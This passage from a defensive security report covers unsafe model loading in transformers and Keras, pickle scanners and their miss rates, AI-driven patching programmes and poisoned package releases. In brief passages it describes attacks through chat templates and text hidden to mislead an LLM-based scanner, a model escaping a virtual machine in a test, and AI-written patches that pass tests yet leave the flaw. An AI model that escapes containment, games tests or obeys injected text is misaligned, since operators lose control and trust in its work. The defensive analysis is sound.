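In September, CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026) described a milder flaw, VU#456290. In transformers 4.49.0 to 5.8.1, one function saves a repository's Python file in a cache folder before asking for permission. If the user refuses, the library doesn't run the file but leaves it on the disk. CERT/CC warns that loading a trusted model later might use that file in environments that reuse cache folders, but it describes no case where this worked. When the note appeared, Hugging Face had not issued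 a fix or replied to CERT/CC. Operators can clear the cache and give each untrusted model a separate one.

Researchers demonstrated these flaws, and none of the accounts describes an attack on a real user. But the flaws still show that leaving `trust_remote_code` off does not make it safe to load a stranger's model on a machine with important credentials.

### Keras's safe mode

Keras has a similar setting, `safe_mode`, which is on by default and blocks Lambda layers that contain compiled Python functions, but it has failed in several ways.

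In CVE-2025-1550, the configuration inside a `.keras` file could name any Python function, and Keras would call it during loading even in safe mode. Version 3.9 limited files to functions from Keras and a few related packages. Researchers then found that some of Keras's own functions could be used in an attack (CVE-2025-8747). Another flaw, CVE-2025-9906, let a file call the Keras function that turns safe mode off. Version 3.11.0 fixed both. These bypasses used functions from a trusted library, and a successful attack on PickleBall would most likely do the same.

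Safe mode was even less useful for the older H5 format. Before version 3.11.3, Keras silently ignored the setting when it opened an H5 file (CVE-2025-9905). Operators should use version 3.11.3 or later and still open unfamiliar Keras files only on an isolated machine.

### Loading an untrusted model

What to do with a model from an unknown publisher depends mainly on what its repository contains.

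| What the repository offers | What to do |
|---|---|
| Safetensors weights and a design the library already supports | Use only the weights and settings, and leave custom code off |
| A pickle that the restricted loader accepts | Convert it to safetensors and discard the pickle |
| A pickle that the restricted loader refuses | Look for a safetensors version from a known publisher, or convert it on a disposable machine |
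| A model that needs its own Python code | Read the code and keep the model isolated whenever it runs, or choose another model |

The steps below cover the first three rows. A team that accepts a model's own Python code has to treat that code like any other untrusted program, even after reading it.

1. Pin the exact revision. Hugging Face gives every version of a repository a long identifier called a commit hash. The team should download by that identifier rather than by a branch name such as `main`. With a pinned revision, every request returns files from the same version, which defeats the diffusers race. The team should fetch only the files it needs and leave out Python code and spare pickles. It should use a tool that downloads files without loading them.

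2. Verify the files. A cryptographic hash shows whether a file has changed, but a hash from the same repository proves little, because anyone who can replace the model can usually replace the hash too. The team should get it from somewhere else, such as the publisher's own website. A digital signature is better. The publisher lists the hash of every file and signs the list with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a tool for signing models this way in 2025. The signature should cover the configuration as well as the weights, since `config.json` alone was enough for the transformers attack. A valid signature shows who published the model, not that the model is harmless, and most public models don't have one.

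3. Convert any pickle on an isolated machine. This should be a virtual machine with no network connection, no credentials and no shared folders. Conversion doesn't need a GPU either, and leaving it out removes the GPU driver as a way to escape. The team loads the pickle with `weights_only` on, using PyTorch 2.10.0 or later, and saves the tensors as safetensors. If the loader refuses, its error message gives the name of the function it blocked. The team can allow that function if it is clearly harmless, such as one that rebuilds a NumPy array. Otherwise it can use PickleBall or, as a last resort, the unrestricted loader.

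4. Take out only the safetensors file and delete the virtual machine. After an unrestricted load, the team has to assume that malicious code ran and could have altered anything on the machine, including the new file. It should therefore check the file on a clean machine with Hugging Face's own reader. The worst a valid file can contain is bad numbers, which the team can look for by comparing the model's answers with published results. Some models also need objects that safetensors can't store, such as lists of labels, and the team has to rebuild these from plain text.

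5. Inspect the settings. Pluto Security recommends rejecting any `config.json` that has unexpected fields beginning with an underscore. The team should also look for an `auto_map` entry, which points to custom Python code, and read the chat template for instructions that don't belong there.

6. Record the result. The team stores the converted weights and the approved settings in its own repository, with their hashes and the original commit hash. It can sign this copy even if the publisher signed nothing. Production servers should load models only from there and check the signature each time.

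7. Load the model with few rights. The server should run as an ordinary user, with `trust_remote_code` off and the Hugging Face libraries in offline mode. Offline mode would block an attack through CVE-2026-4372, because the library could not download the second repository. Pluto Security also advises keeping production credentials out of any process that loads models and restricting its outgoing connections. A public server does have to answer users, but it rarely needs to contact unfamiliar addresses.

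## Scanning model files and what scanners miss

A restricted loader protects only the people who use it. Hugging Face can't control how its users load the files it hosts, and few companies can check how every researcher loads them. But Hugging Face and companies can both run a scanner, a program that examines a model file before users load it and reports whether it looks malicious. Static scanners read the file without running it, while dynamic scanners load it on an isolated machine and record what it does.

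### How static scanners work

A static scanner for pickles takes three steps:

1. It finds the pickle. A PyTorch file is usually an archive, so the scanner has to open it first.
2. It lists the functions and classes that the pickle imports. For the pickle that prints "hello", the list has one entry, Python's `print` function.
3. It compares the list with a denylist, an allowlist or both.

*SafePickle* (2026) notes that most scanners look only at the imports. This is fast, but the name of a function doesn't show what a file uses it for. Python's `getattr`, for example, fetches part of an object by name. An attacker can use it to reach a dangerous function, while the YOLO image-recognition models use it to fetch one of their own ordinary functions. A scanner with `getattr` on its denylist flags both.

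The most popular scanner is picklescan, which has one list of dangerous functions and another of safe ones. Hugging Face wrote a similar tool, then contributed to picklescan instead. ModelScan, from the security company Protect AI, uses a denylist and also handles Keras and TensorFlow files.

Fickling, from the security company Trail of Bits, translates a pickle into readable Python code without running it, according to its page on PyPI. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) describes the tool's allowlist for machine learning, which the company built from 3,000 popular files. In the company's own test, this list caught every malicious file and passed 99% of the safe ones. Fickling can also enforce the list while a program loads a pickle, so it also works as a restricted loader.

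*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) calls Hugging Face the only major model hub with built-in scanners. Hugging Face checks every upload with the antivirus program ClamAV and lists the imports of any pickle beside the file. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* warns that the import check is "not 100% foolproof" and leaves users to decide whether a file is safe. The same page says ClamAV doesn't cover pickle attacks, but Cisco, which develops ClamAV, has since added detection for them. Hugging Face also shows results from Protect AI, JFrog and, since October 2025, VirusTotal (2025), which collects the verdicts of many antivirus programs.

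### How dynamic scanners work

Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, describe a dynamic scanner called ModelShield. It works as follows:

1. It identifies the file's format and picks a prepared Python environment with the right framework.
2. It loads the model in a separate process with limited memory and time, then gives the model made-up input. Some malicious code runs only when a model makes a prediction, as in 19 of the 41 malicious models that Ali and Case found on Hugging Face.
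3. It records system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel, for example to open a file or connect to another machine. Loading an ordinary model can produce thousands of these, so ModelShield tracks which ones the model caused.
4. It compares the calls with 195 patterns of attack. Reading a private key isn't enough to raise an alarm, but reading one and then sending a similar amount of data to an outside address is.

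Disguising a function or packing a file strangely does little to hide an attacker's code from a dynamic scanner, because the code still makes the same system calls when it runs. But the scanner can't detect code that stays inactive during the test. Such code may wait for a certain input or date, need a package that isn't installed, or work only on Windows.

A dynamic scanner deliberately runs the attacker's code, so it needs a disposable virtual machine with no credentials. The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face began on a machine that processed strangers' files.

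### Why static scanners miss malicious files

One reason scanners miss malicious files is that, as with SGLang's filter, a denylist can't name every dangerous function. JFrog describes a model that Hugging Face's checks had marked as safe. Its pickle called an ordinary transformers library function that downloaded and loaded a second model containing the malicious code. Ali and Case tested scanners on 15 published examples that reach dangerous code through various functions. ModelScan caught 7, picklescan caught 11, another open-source scanner called ModelAudit caught 14, and Fickling caught all 15.

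The other cause is that a scanner may read a file differently from the program that loads it. If PyTorch loads a pickle that the scanner overlooked, even a perfect denylist won't catch it. Of ten published examples that tested how scanners find and read pickles, ModelScan caught two, picklescan and Fickling three each, and ModelAudit five. ModelShield caught all the examples in both groups.

picklescan has received CVEs for both kinds of failure. Sonatype, a software security company, reported four (CVE-2025-1716, CVE-2025-1889, CVE-2025-1944 and CVE-2025-1945), which the developers had fixed by version 0.0.23. One concerned code that picklescan didn't treat as dangerous, and the others concerned files it overlooked or couldn't read properly. JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) announced three more in December 2025, all critical. KBI.Media's *PyTorch Users at Risk*, a repost of that article,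 gives a score of 9.3 for one of them, CVE-2025-10155, a mistake in how picklescan identified a file's type.

At least one attacker has used this kind of mismatch on Hugging Face. On 27 March 2026 someone uploaded a fake Qwen2 model, `LQCTestingSpace/lqc_model`, that opened a reverse shell when loaded. The uploader had packaged the pickle in an old PyTorch format that scanners handled badly. People downloaded the model 108 times over three days, and none of the site's scanners flagged it before ModelShield detected it. The weights file was about 10 kB, whereas a real model of that kind needs roughly 300 MB, so checking the file size would have raised suspicion.

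### Tests on the PickleBall models

Kellas and colleagues ran ModelScan and ModelTracer, an earlier dynamic scanner, on the 84 malicious and 252 benign models they had used to test PickleBall. Ali and Case later tried five other tools on the same models and got the same result for ModelScan. They used picklescan 1.0.4, ModelScan 0.8.8, Fickling 0.1.11 and ModelAudit 0.2.45.

| Scanner | Type | Malicious models caught, of 84 | False alarms, of 252 |
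|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Static | 75 | 16 |
| picklescan | Static | 79 | 16 |
| ModelAudit | Static | 82 | 91 |
| Fickling | Static | 2 | 252 |
| ModelTracer | Dynamic | 44 | 0 |
| ModelShield | Dynamic | 47 | 0 |
| DynaHug | Dynamic | 84 | 252 |

ModelScan missed nine malicious models (10.7%). Five used functions not on its denylist, three loaded further content that it couldn't detect in the file, and one contained a marker that made it stop reading early.

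ModelTracer missed 40 models (47.6%), mainly because it raised alarms for starting programs and opening network connections but not for reading or writing files. DynaHug learns from examples what normal loading looks like. The version Ali and Case used, which was trained on text-generating models, flagged every model in the test.

Of the 37 models ModelShield missed, 23 ran code that did nothing ModelShield counts as harmful, and 16 of those only printed text. Nine others needed Windows or missing packages, four were broken, and one contained no malicious code. A model that prints a word is harmless, but a company would probably still want to know that somebody had put unexpected code in it. If the aim is to find any such code, ModelShield missed nearly half of it.

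### DITTO and PickleBench

Qin and colleagues built DITTO to reduce both misses and false alarms. It uses the framework's own loader to open the file, so it examines the same pickle that PyTorch would load. It then follows the pickle's instructions but inserts a placeholder wherever the pickle would import or call a function that isn't on PyTorch's allowlist. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash by default, is then used to check whether the steps involving those placeholders look like an attack or the normal rebuilding of a model.

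The team tested DITTO in 2026 on PickleBench, a collection of 959 benign and 92 malicious files. PickleBench contains all the PickleBall models, with the mislabelled one moved to the benign group. The team added 706 benign files that Hugging Face had marked unsafe or not successfully scanned, and nine malicious files of its own.

| Scanner | Files scanned, of 1,051 | False alarms | Malicious files missed | Average time |
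|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 833 | 4.9% | 8.4% | 0.16 s |
| picklescan | 1,033 | 28.7% | 0% | 0.21 s |
| Fickling | 1,039 | 99.5% | 1.2% | 0.25 s |
| DITTO | 1,051 | 0.7% | 0% | 4.2 s |

The percentages leave out files that a tool failed to scan. None of the three older scanners could read seven of the malicious files, so picklescan's 0% doesn't mean it caught all 92. ModelScan's figures imply that it missed seven malicious files and couldn't read nine, together 17% of the 92. An operator can block the unreadable malicious files by rejecting every file the scanner can't read, but with ModelScan this would also block about 209 benign files.

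Ali and Case found that Fickling caught almost no malicious files, but Qin and colleagues found that it caught nearly all of them in a collection that included 83 of the same files. Ali and Case say that Fickling couldn't open PyTorch archives, so the difference probably comes from how each team ran it and counted errors. The 99.5% false-alarm rate comes from Fickling's default allowlist, which permits only a few built-in functions, so it doesn't contradict Trail of Bits' result for the longer machine-learning list.

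Qin and colleagues' figures imply that picklescan raised about 95 false alarms on the benign PickleBall models, while Ali and Case counted 16. Qin and colleagues probably counted warnings about unfamiliar functions as alarms. Published rates depend heavily on such choices, so anyone choosing a scanner should try it on their own files with the settings they intend to use.

DITTO had the best results, but its developers chose the benchmark, and its accuracy depends on the language model it uses. With GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, it missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, though most of those it missed were harmless demonstrations. With Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, it made no mistakes. With the default model, it raised 20 false alarms over three runs, and in seven of them the model's verdict contradicted its reasoning. An attacker could hide text in a pickle to mislead the language model. This didn't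 work in the team's preliminary test, but a determined attacker could make many attempts.

### How many alarms are real

Malicious models are rare, so even a small false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than correct ones. Ali and Case found 41 malicious models among 105,000 uploaded to Hugging Face in spring 2026, or about one in 2,560. They called only two of the 41 real-world malware.

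Suppose someone scans 100,000 pickle files and one in 2,500 is malicious. That makes 40 malicious files and 99,960 benign ones. If ModelScan can read them all and has the error rates from PickleBench:

- False alarms = 99,960 × 0.049 = 4,898
- Malicious files passed = 40 × 0.084 = 3.4
- Malicious files caught = 40 − 3.4 = 36.6

About 0.7% of the alarms are real. At ten minutes each, checking all of them would take about 820 hours, and three or four malicious files would still get through. The same calculation for the other scanners gives:

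| Scanner | False alarms | Malicious files passed | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 4,898 | 3.4 | 0.7% |
| picklescan | 28,689 | 0 | 0.1% |
| Fickling | 99,460 | 0.5 | 0.04% |
| DITTO | 700 | 0 | 5.4% |

The zero miss rates are optimistic, because a scanner that misses 1% of malicious files would still have about a 40% chance of catching all 92. Attackers can also test a file against public scanners and change it until it passes, so miss rates on old samples understate the risk from a careful attacker.

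The share of a scanner's alarms that are real depends as much on how common malicious files are as on the scanner's error rates. Malicious files are probably more common among pickles than among all models, since safetensors files can't contain code. If one file in 250 were malicious, 36% of DITTO's alarms would be real.

Ali and Case saw the same effect in practice. They ran all four static scanners on 10,000 models, and at least one scanner flagged 565 of them. Only eight of the flagged models (1.4%) were malicious, and ModelShield caught five of those eight.

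### Where to scan

Scanning on upload protects the most people, and only the hub can do it. By April 2025, Protect AI had scanned 4.47 million versions of models on Hugging Face, according to its *4M Models Scanned*. One copy of ModelShield can process about 4,856 models a day, so 31 copies would need about a month to scan that many.

A hub also can't reject every suspicious file without removing many legitimate models, so it mostly attaches labels. JFrog, which sells a competing scanner, found in 2025 that more than 96% of the models labelled unsafe because of pickle scanning were harmless. Qin and colleagues, who weren't selling a scanner, inspected 21 files with that label in popular new repositories and found them all harmless. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* explains that JFrog's tool examines the code it finds in a file because such code is not always malicious.

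A company has more control when it imports a model into its internal store. Cloudsmith's *Securing LLM dependencies against serialisation attacks* gives an example rule that admits only models Hugging Face has marked safe. Of the 10,125 possible pickles that Qin and colleagues examined, 5,840 had that label, so the rule would refuse the other 42%. That may be acceptable if staff can easily request a review, but otherwise they will look for ways around the store.

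A company usually imports few enough files that it can use slower scanners. Scanning 500 pickles a year with ModelShield would take about two and a half hours of computing time. At the PickleBench rates, DITTO would raise three or four false alarms on those files, and picklescan would raise about 143.

McRee, writing for the SANS Internet Storm Center, recommends also scanning models after training and again before deployment. The scan after training can catch code that a compromised training tool added. Before deployment, comparing the file's hash with the approved one is a better way to detect tampering than scanning again. Another scan is useful if the scanner has improved since the earlier scan. For example, when picklescan's developers fix a bypass, the company should update the tool and rescan every pickle in its store, since the old version may have approved a malicious one.

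Scanners also process hostile files, so they need patching and isolation like other parsers. Cisco tested its own scanner with deliberately odd pickle files, and found and fixed two bugs that made it crash. A pipeline that treats a crash as a pass would let through any file that crashes the scanner.

### One layer or false assurance

Scanning is worthwhile because most malicious uploads are crude and a scan takes almost no effort. Of the 41 malicious models from Hugging Face, ModelAudit caught 38, Fickling 33, picklescan 23 and ModelScan 12. Ali and Case recommend using static and dynamic scanners together because they miss different files. A static scanner can find code that would stay inactive in a test, and a dynamic scanner can catch code that a static one fails to recognise.

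Critics worry that people who see hundreds of false alarms will learn to ignore them. JFrog counted more than 28,000 models marked "suspicious" on Hugging Face, including a legitimate one with 3 million downloads a month. Critics also worry that a clean result can do more harm, because someone whose model won't open in PyTorch's restricted loader may take a "safe" label as reason enough to switch the loader off.

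A pickle scan also covers only part of a repository. The GGUF models that Düzgün found carried their instructions in chat templates, and other attackers have used Python files or scripts that people run themselves. ThreatRoundup reports that the second model the AI agent's account uploaded in November 2026 had no weights and that Hugging Face gave no warning about it.

These are strong objections to using a scan in place of a safe format or a restricted loader, but not to adding a scan to them. A team can avoid most of the false assurance by deciding in advance what each result means. It should reject any file the scanner can't read, and any file the scanner flags unless someone can explain why the model needs the flagged function. A file that passes should still go through the restricted loader and conversion to safetensors.

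## Automated patching

Much of the work in patching is repetitive. Someone notices an advisory, changes a version number, rebuilds an image and reruns the same tests. Software can take over parts of this, but people use the term "automated patching" for three different kinds of tool. A dependency bot updates a project to a package version that already contains the fix. A rebuild pipeline puts fixed packages into new images and deploys them. An AI repair system looks for unfixed flaws and writes the fixes itself.

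### Dependency bots and rebuild pipelines

GitHub's Dependabot and the open-source Renovate read the files in which a project lists its packages. When a newer version appears, or an advisory covers the version in use, the bot proposes a change to the version number. The project's tests run on the change before a developer accepts it. Some teams have changes accepted automatically if the tests pass. That is riskier for AI software than for most programs, because many projects run their tests on machines without GPUs, where the tests can miss faults in code that needs one.

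A bot only checks the packages listed in those files, so it won't update the GPU driver or the old libxml2 inside the igraph package, or change a dangerous setting. Version pinning can also block its updates, because a proposal to upgrade PyTorch alone will fail to install if vLLM needs the old version.

A rebuild pipeline automatically rebuilds and tests a server update, then rolls it out in stages. Some companies supply the fixed packages for it as a service. One of them, Determinate Systems, promises to fix critical flaws within 7 days, high-severity flaws within 15, medium within 45 and low within 90. Its *Determinate Secure Packages CVE Remediation Dashboard* (2026) showed 933 flaws fixed on time in the 30 days to 27 August, 82 still open and none overdue.

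Those are the vendor's own figures, and they measure when a fixed package was ready rather than when customers installed it. Seven days is also a long time to leave a public server unpatched, since someone attacked the LMDeploy decoy within days of disclosure.

### How an AI system repairs a flaw

The US defence research agency DARPA ran a competition for AI repair systems, the AI Cyber Challenge, from 2023 to 2025. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, studied the code and results of all seven finalists. The systems differed a great deal in design but followed roughly the same steps:

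1. Find a suspect. A fuzzer sends a program huge numbers of altered inputs and keeps the ones that reach new code. Language models read the code, guess where a flaw might be and write small scripts that produce inputs a fuzzer would rarely hit on, such as a valid PDF with a certain kind of form inside.
2. Reproduce the failure. The system needs an input that makes the program fail reliably, which weeds out most false alarms. This is harder than it sounds. One flaw crashed the program only on the second run, so systems that ran each input once threw away good evidence.
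3. Locate the cause. Programs often crash some distance from the mistake. Popa and Flynn (2025), in *Introducing CodeMender*, give an example from Google DeepMind's repair system. The crash report pointed to a buffer overflow, but the real mistake was in how the program kept track of nested XML elements.
4. Propose a change. The winning system had eight repair agents of different designs and stopped when one of them produced a patch that passed its checks.
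5. Test it. The system builds the patched program, replays the input that used to crash it and usually runs the project's own tests. If anything fails, the model gets the error message and tries again.
6. Review it. Outside a competition, a maintainer reads the patch and decides whether to accept it. DARPA's organisers instead tested each patch against the crashing inputs from every team.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

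In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, the seven systems ran for about 143 hours without human help. They worked on real C and Java projects in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that together they found 54 of these (86%) and patched 43 (68%). In the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37% and 25%. Some accounts give lower percentages for the final because DARPA at first counted 70 planted flaws and later corrected the total.

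The teams took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted and wrote patches for 11 of them. Zhang and colleagues instead report 25 real flaws, of which teams patched 12.

DARPA gives the cost as about $152 per task. Its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines a task as any one of four results: an input that proves a flaw, a patch, a verdict on somebody else's bug report, or a bundle linking these. The $152 is therefore not the cost of repairing a flaw. The teams spent $359,000 in all, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws they patched. That overstates what one system would cost, since seven teams were doing the same work in parallel, but it is probably closer to what a buyer would want to know.

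The results are also weaker evidence about difficult repairs than the percentages suggest. Zhang and colleagues found that a standard fuzzer could find 34 of the 63 flaws without any AI. The language models were most useful on the rest. The systems found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed, often ones that could be reached only with a correctly structured file or a specific encoding. Much of the ranking depended on reliability, since the systems that came second and third both stopped working partway through.

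Every scored project already had test programs that feed inputs to its code. Much of the machine-learning stack would be harder to test this way, because running a GPU driver or a server spread over eight GPUs requires the hardware.

### Patches that pass every test and are still wrong

Zhang and colleagues also tested how many AI-written patches are correct. They gave two repair agents each of the 63 planted flaws and an input that triggered it. One agent was Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding tool, and the other was a simple agent built for security repairs. Both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, and ran three times on each flaw. Two people independently reviewed each patch that built correctly, stopped the crash and passed the project's tests.

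| Agent | Flaws with a patch that passed every automatic check | Wrong on review | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53 | 20 (38%) | 33 |
| Security agent | 57 | 26 (46%) | 31 |

Current models are much stronger, so the error rates are probably lower now, but the ways in which patches fail are likely to change more slowly.

A patch can stop one exploit and leave the flaw. In the earlier example of an integer overflow in a GPU driver, the size of 268,435,457 records wraps round to 16 bytes. Suppose a patch rejects exactly that number of records. The test input no longer crashes the driver, and every ordinary program still works, so the patch passes. But the size of 268,435,458 records wraps round to 32 bytes, so a request for that many causes the same overflow. A correct patch rejects any request above 268,435,455 records, or does the calculation with a larger number type.

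Few real patches are that crude, but many that failed review had a similar weakness. Some added a check where the program crashed but left the mistake that caused the crash. For programs stuck in an endless loop, agents often limited the number of iterations instead of correcting the loop. One patch cleared a dangling pointer only where it had caused the crash, although the faulty memory function could leave the same pointer elsewhere.

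Other patches removed the flaw but changed what the program did. One gave images the wrong colours at their edges, and no test covered that. Another introduced a memory leak.

In the competition itself, the teams' accuracy ranged from 23% to 100%, and the winner's was 84%. The more accurate systems tended to test each patch against several crashing inputs, fuzz the patched program again or have a model criticise the patch. None of these checks guarantees accuracy, since the team with the lowest accuracy also fuzzed its patches.

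Writing the patches for the experiment cost $341 in model fees. Checking them took two person-weeks, which at $100 an hour would cost about $8,000, more than 20 times the model fees.

### The programmes of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

In the six months to October 2025, open-source projects accepted 72 security fixes from Google DeepMind's CodeMender. People reviewed every patch before submitting it. CodeMender can also rewrite code to rule out a whole class of flaws. In libwebp, an image library, it added annotations that make the compiler insert bounds checks. Popa and Flynn say the annotations would have made it impossible to exploit a flaw that attackers used against iPhones in 2023.

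In July 2026 Google connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz, its free fuzzing service for open-source projects. According to *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026), C and C++ projects already using the service now receive proposed patches for memory errors along with the bug reports. CodeMender starts from a crash that the fuzzer has reproduced, which avoids most false alarms. Google's engineers check each patch during the test phase, and Google sends none to projects that ban AI-written code.

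OpenAI's tool, Codex Security, scanned 1.2 million code changes in 30 days and reported 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings, according to The Hacker News (2026). In June 2026, OpenAI started a programme called Patch the Planet with the security company Trail of Bits to get more flaws fixed. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) says the models "produce a high volume of false positives", so engineers confirm every finding before a maintainer sees it. The engineers also write patches, and maintainers had merged 37 by the launch, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026).

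Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026, giving selected organisations a model called Claude Mythos Preview to search their own code for flaws. Anthropic also searches open-source projects itself. Outside security firms check many of the findings, and it sends others straight to maintainers, some of whom ask for unchecked reports.

| Programme | Date of count | Flaws reported | Fixes accepted |
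|---|---|---|---|
| CodeMender | October 2025 | Not given | 72 |
| Patch the Planet | 2026, undated | 2,055 | 472 (23%) |
| Anthropic's open-source work | 2 November 2026 | 5,087 | 629 (12%) |

The counts aren't strictly comparable, because each programme decides what to report. Still, Patch the Planet's higher rate is likely partly due to the engineers who write patches. Trail of Bits had written 679 patches, and maintainers had merged about 70% of them.

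Anthropic's figures have drawn the most criticism. In June, Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic withheld the details. About five months into the project, Garrity (2026) compared Anthropic's summary with its public ledger in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* and found 421 fixes in the summary but 202 in the ledger. He also found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, but anyone can check his comparison against the ledger.

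Anthropic (2026) reports much better agreement, 88%, between Claude's ratings and those of the security firms Anthropic hired. The maintainers' ratings are more useful to an operator, since maintainers know which parts of their code an attacker can reach.

### Few results in the machine-learning stack

These programmes have published few results for the software that runs AI models. Anthropic's public list of CVEs in November contained none in PyTorch, vLLM, llama.cpp or NVIDIA's drivers. Its models may still have found flaws there, because Anthropic keeps most entries hidden until maintainers have had time to fix them.

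The list does include flaws in the layers underneath. One, in runc, let a malicious container image write to the host's files through a link. Others allowed privilege escalation in the Linux kernel. A flaw in Firecracker, software for running small virtual machines, could let a guest write outside its memory. OpenAI's programme covers Python and aiohttp, a networking library that vLLM uses. Fixes to these projects help AI systems indirectly, once operators install them.

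The clearest results for AI software come from Trend Micro, whose ÆSIR system uses AI to find flaws and people to confirm them. *Introducing ÆSIR* claims 21 CVEs since mid-2025, but it lists two identifiers twice, so the total is 19. They cover NVIDIA's Megatron-LM, a library for training language models, MLflow, and several of Tencent's models. Most involve unsafe deserialization, a well-known mistake.

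ÆSIR did not write the fixes, and in one case NVIDIA's were incomplete, as its first patch for the Container Toolkit had been. In August 2025, NVIDIA patched two flaws in Isaac GR00T, its software for robots. One let an attacker run code as root through a function that loaded PyTorch data. Trend Micro found a way around each patch, and NVIDIA patched both flaws again in November.

There is almost no public evidence of automated patching for GPU drivers. NVIDIA publishes the names of people who report flaws, and nearly all are individuals or research teams. One entry from 2026, CVE-2025-33250, credits an "Automated Vulnerability Discovery Engine" called Atuin alongside several researchers. Other reporters may have used AI too, since the list names reporters rather than their tools. No public record shows an AI-written patch in NVIDIA's drivers, so operators should not count on getting one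 sooner than NVIDIA's usual bulletins.

### More reports than maintainers can handle

Finding flaws has become much quicker than fixing them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that maintainers needed two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw, and that some had asked the company to slow down. By then, they had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws the company had reported to them. Between Garrity's analysis and early November, the number of reports sent to maintainers roughly doubled, while the number of patches rose by half.

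Sending a patch with each report helps only if the patch is good. Kilian and Ingram acknowledge that many AI-written patches take up more of maintainers' time than they save. A maintainer quoted by Trail of Bits said other AI reports usually describe a real bug but are "almost always wrong about the security model of our project". That mistake is a particular risk with software such as PyTorch and Ray, whose developers regard running other people's code as a feature.

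Some projects don't have enough people to respond even to careful reports. CERT/CC wrote its own patch for SGLang and still got no reply. An AI system could have written that patch sooner, but somebody would still have had to review it, test it with large models and publish a release.

Companies fixing their own code move faster. Anthropic says its customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. An operator could use a model the same way to patch its own launch scripts and its changes to vLLM, as long as an engineer reads every patch and the tests cover more than the input that caused the crash.

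The repair agent needs isolation because it runs code and deliberately provokes crashes. Trail of Bits asked a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to escape from a virtual machine. It escaped three times, the last time by combining three previously unknown flaws it had found. A virtual machine is still worth using, but the agent also needs a separate host with no production credentials and very limited network access.

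### Attacks built from published fixes

Attackers can compare the code before and after a fix to see which check was missing, then work out how to exploit machines that haven't been updated. This used to take an expert days or weeks, but AI models can now do much of it. OpenAI says GPT-5.5-Cyber produced 24 working privilege-escalation exploits for the Linux kernel. Trail of Bits built a system that reads old CVEs and searches other projects for the same mistakes. Attackers could do the same, though it's unclear from these demonstrations how often they do.

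A recently reported Linux flaw shows how long the opportunity can last. Tencent's security researchers found the flaw, called Vghost, in vhost, a part of the kernel that speeds up networking for virtual machines and containers. The Hacker News' *AI-Found Linux Kernel Flaw Gives Local Users Root* (2026) attributes it to two reasonable changes. In 2017, developers added a store of addresses that the kernel had already checked. In 2020, they moved the checking of new addresses to a later step, which the kernel skipped if it found an entry in that store. A local user could exploit this to become root.

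Tencent released the fix on 3 August 2026 and published working demonstrations on 12 October. In the ten weeks between, anyone could study the fix, but operators who waited for news of an exploit had no particular reason to install it quickly.

Faster patching can't prevent attacks that begin before there is a patch. Czarniak (2026), in *Demystifying AI Exploits*, cites a finding by the security company Mandiant that exploitation now begins, on average, seven days before a patch exists. Until then, an operator has to rely on closed ports, separate machines and limited credentials.

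### Why reported flaws are rising

stack.watch counted 418 NVIDIA vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November, compared with 174 in all of 2025 and 34 in 2024. September's driver bulletin alone had 114 CVEs. It is tempting to credit AI, but NVIDIA hasn't said so, and the cause remains open. NVIDIA also sells more software than it used to, more researchers study it, and a company can start assigning identifiers to bugs that it once fixed quietly.

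The link is clear for some other software. Anthropic reports that Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with an earlier model in Firefox 148. *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days* reports that a system from the company AISLE found all twelve new flaws announced in January 2026 in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

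CVEs credited to AI are still a small part of the total. Anthropic's work had led to 230 by November, while Trend Micro puts the total for 2025 at more than 48,000. Sonatype's *The AI Vulnerability Storm* found that companies had claimed far more findings than they had published. For early 2026, it counted about 31 public CVEs from Anthropic's models and roughly 3,000 further claimed findings. Many of those findings may be published later, and researchers don't always mention using AI, so credits probably understate AI's share.

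### Poisoned releases and the case for waiting

Automatic updates create a risk of their own, because the newest version of a package is sometimes malicious. Three cases involve AI software.

In December 2022 someone uploaded a package called torchtriton to PyPI, Python's public package index. PyTorch's nightly builds, which developers use to test new features, depended on a package of the same name from PyTorch's own server, but Python's installer downloaded the one on PyPI instead. From 25 to 30 December, people who installed the nightly build on Linux got a program that sent SSH keys and other files to the attacker. PyTorch's stable releases were not affected.

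In December 2024 attackers got into the automated build system of Ultralytics, which develops the popular YOLO image-recognition software. The source code on GitHub looked normal, but version 8.3.41 on PyPI contained a cryptocurrency miner. The developers released 8.3.42 as a replacement before they had found the cause, and it also contained the miner, so users who updated quickly to remove the malware installed it again.

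In March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a library that lets a program use models from many companies. The versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, collected cloud credentials, SSH keys and other secrets. The malicious code in 1.82.8 ran whenever Python started, even in programs that never used LiteLLM. The attackers had stolen the project's publishing credentials through a compromised release of Trivy, a vulnerability scanner that LiteLLM's build system ran. PyPI blocked both versions within hours.

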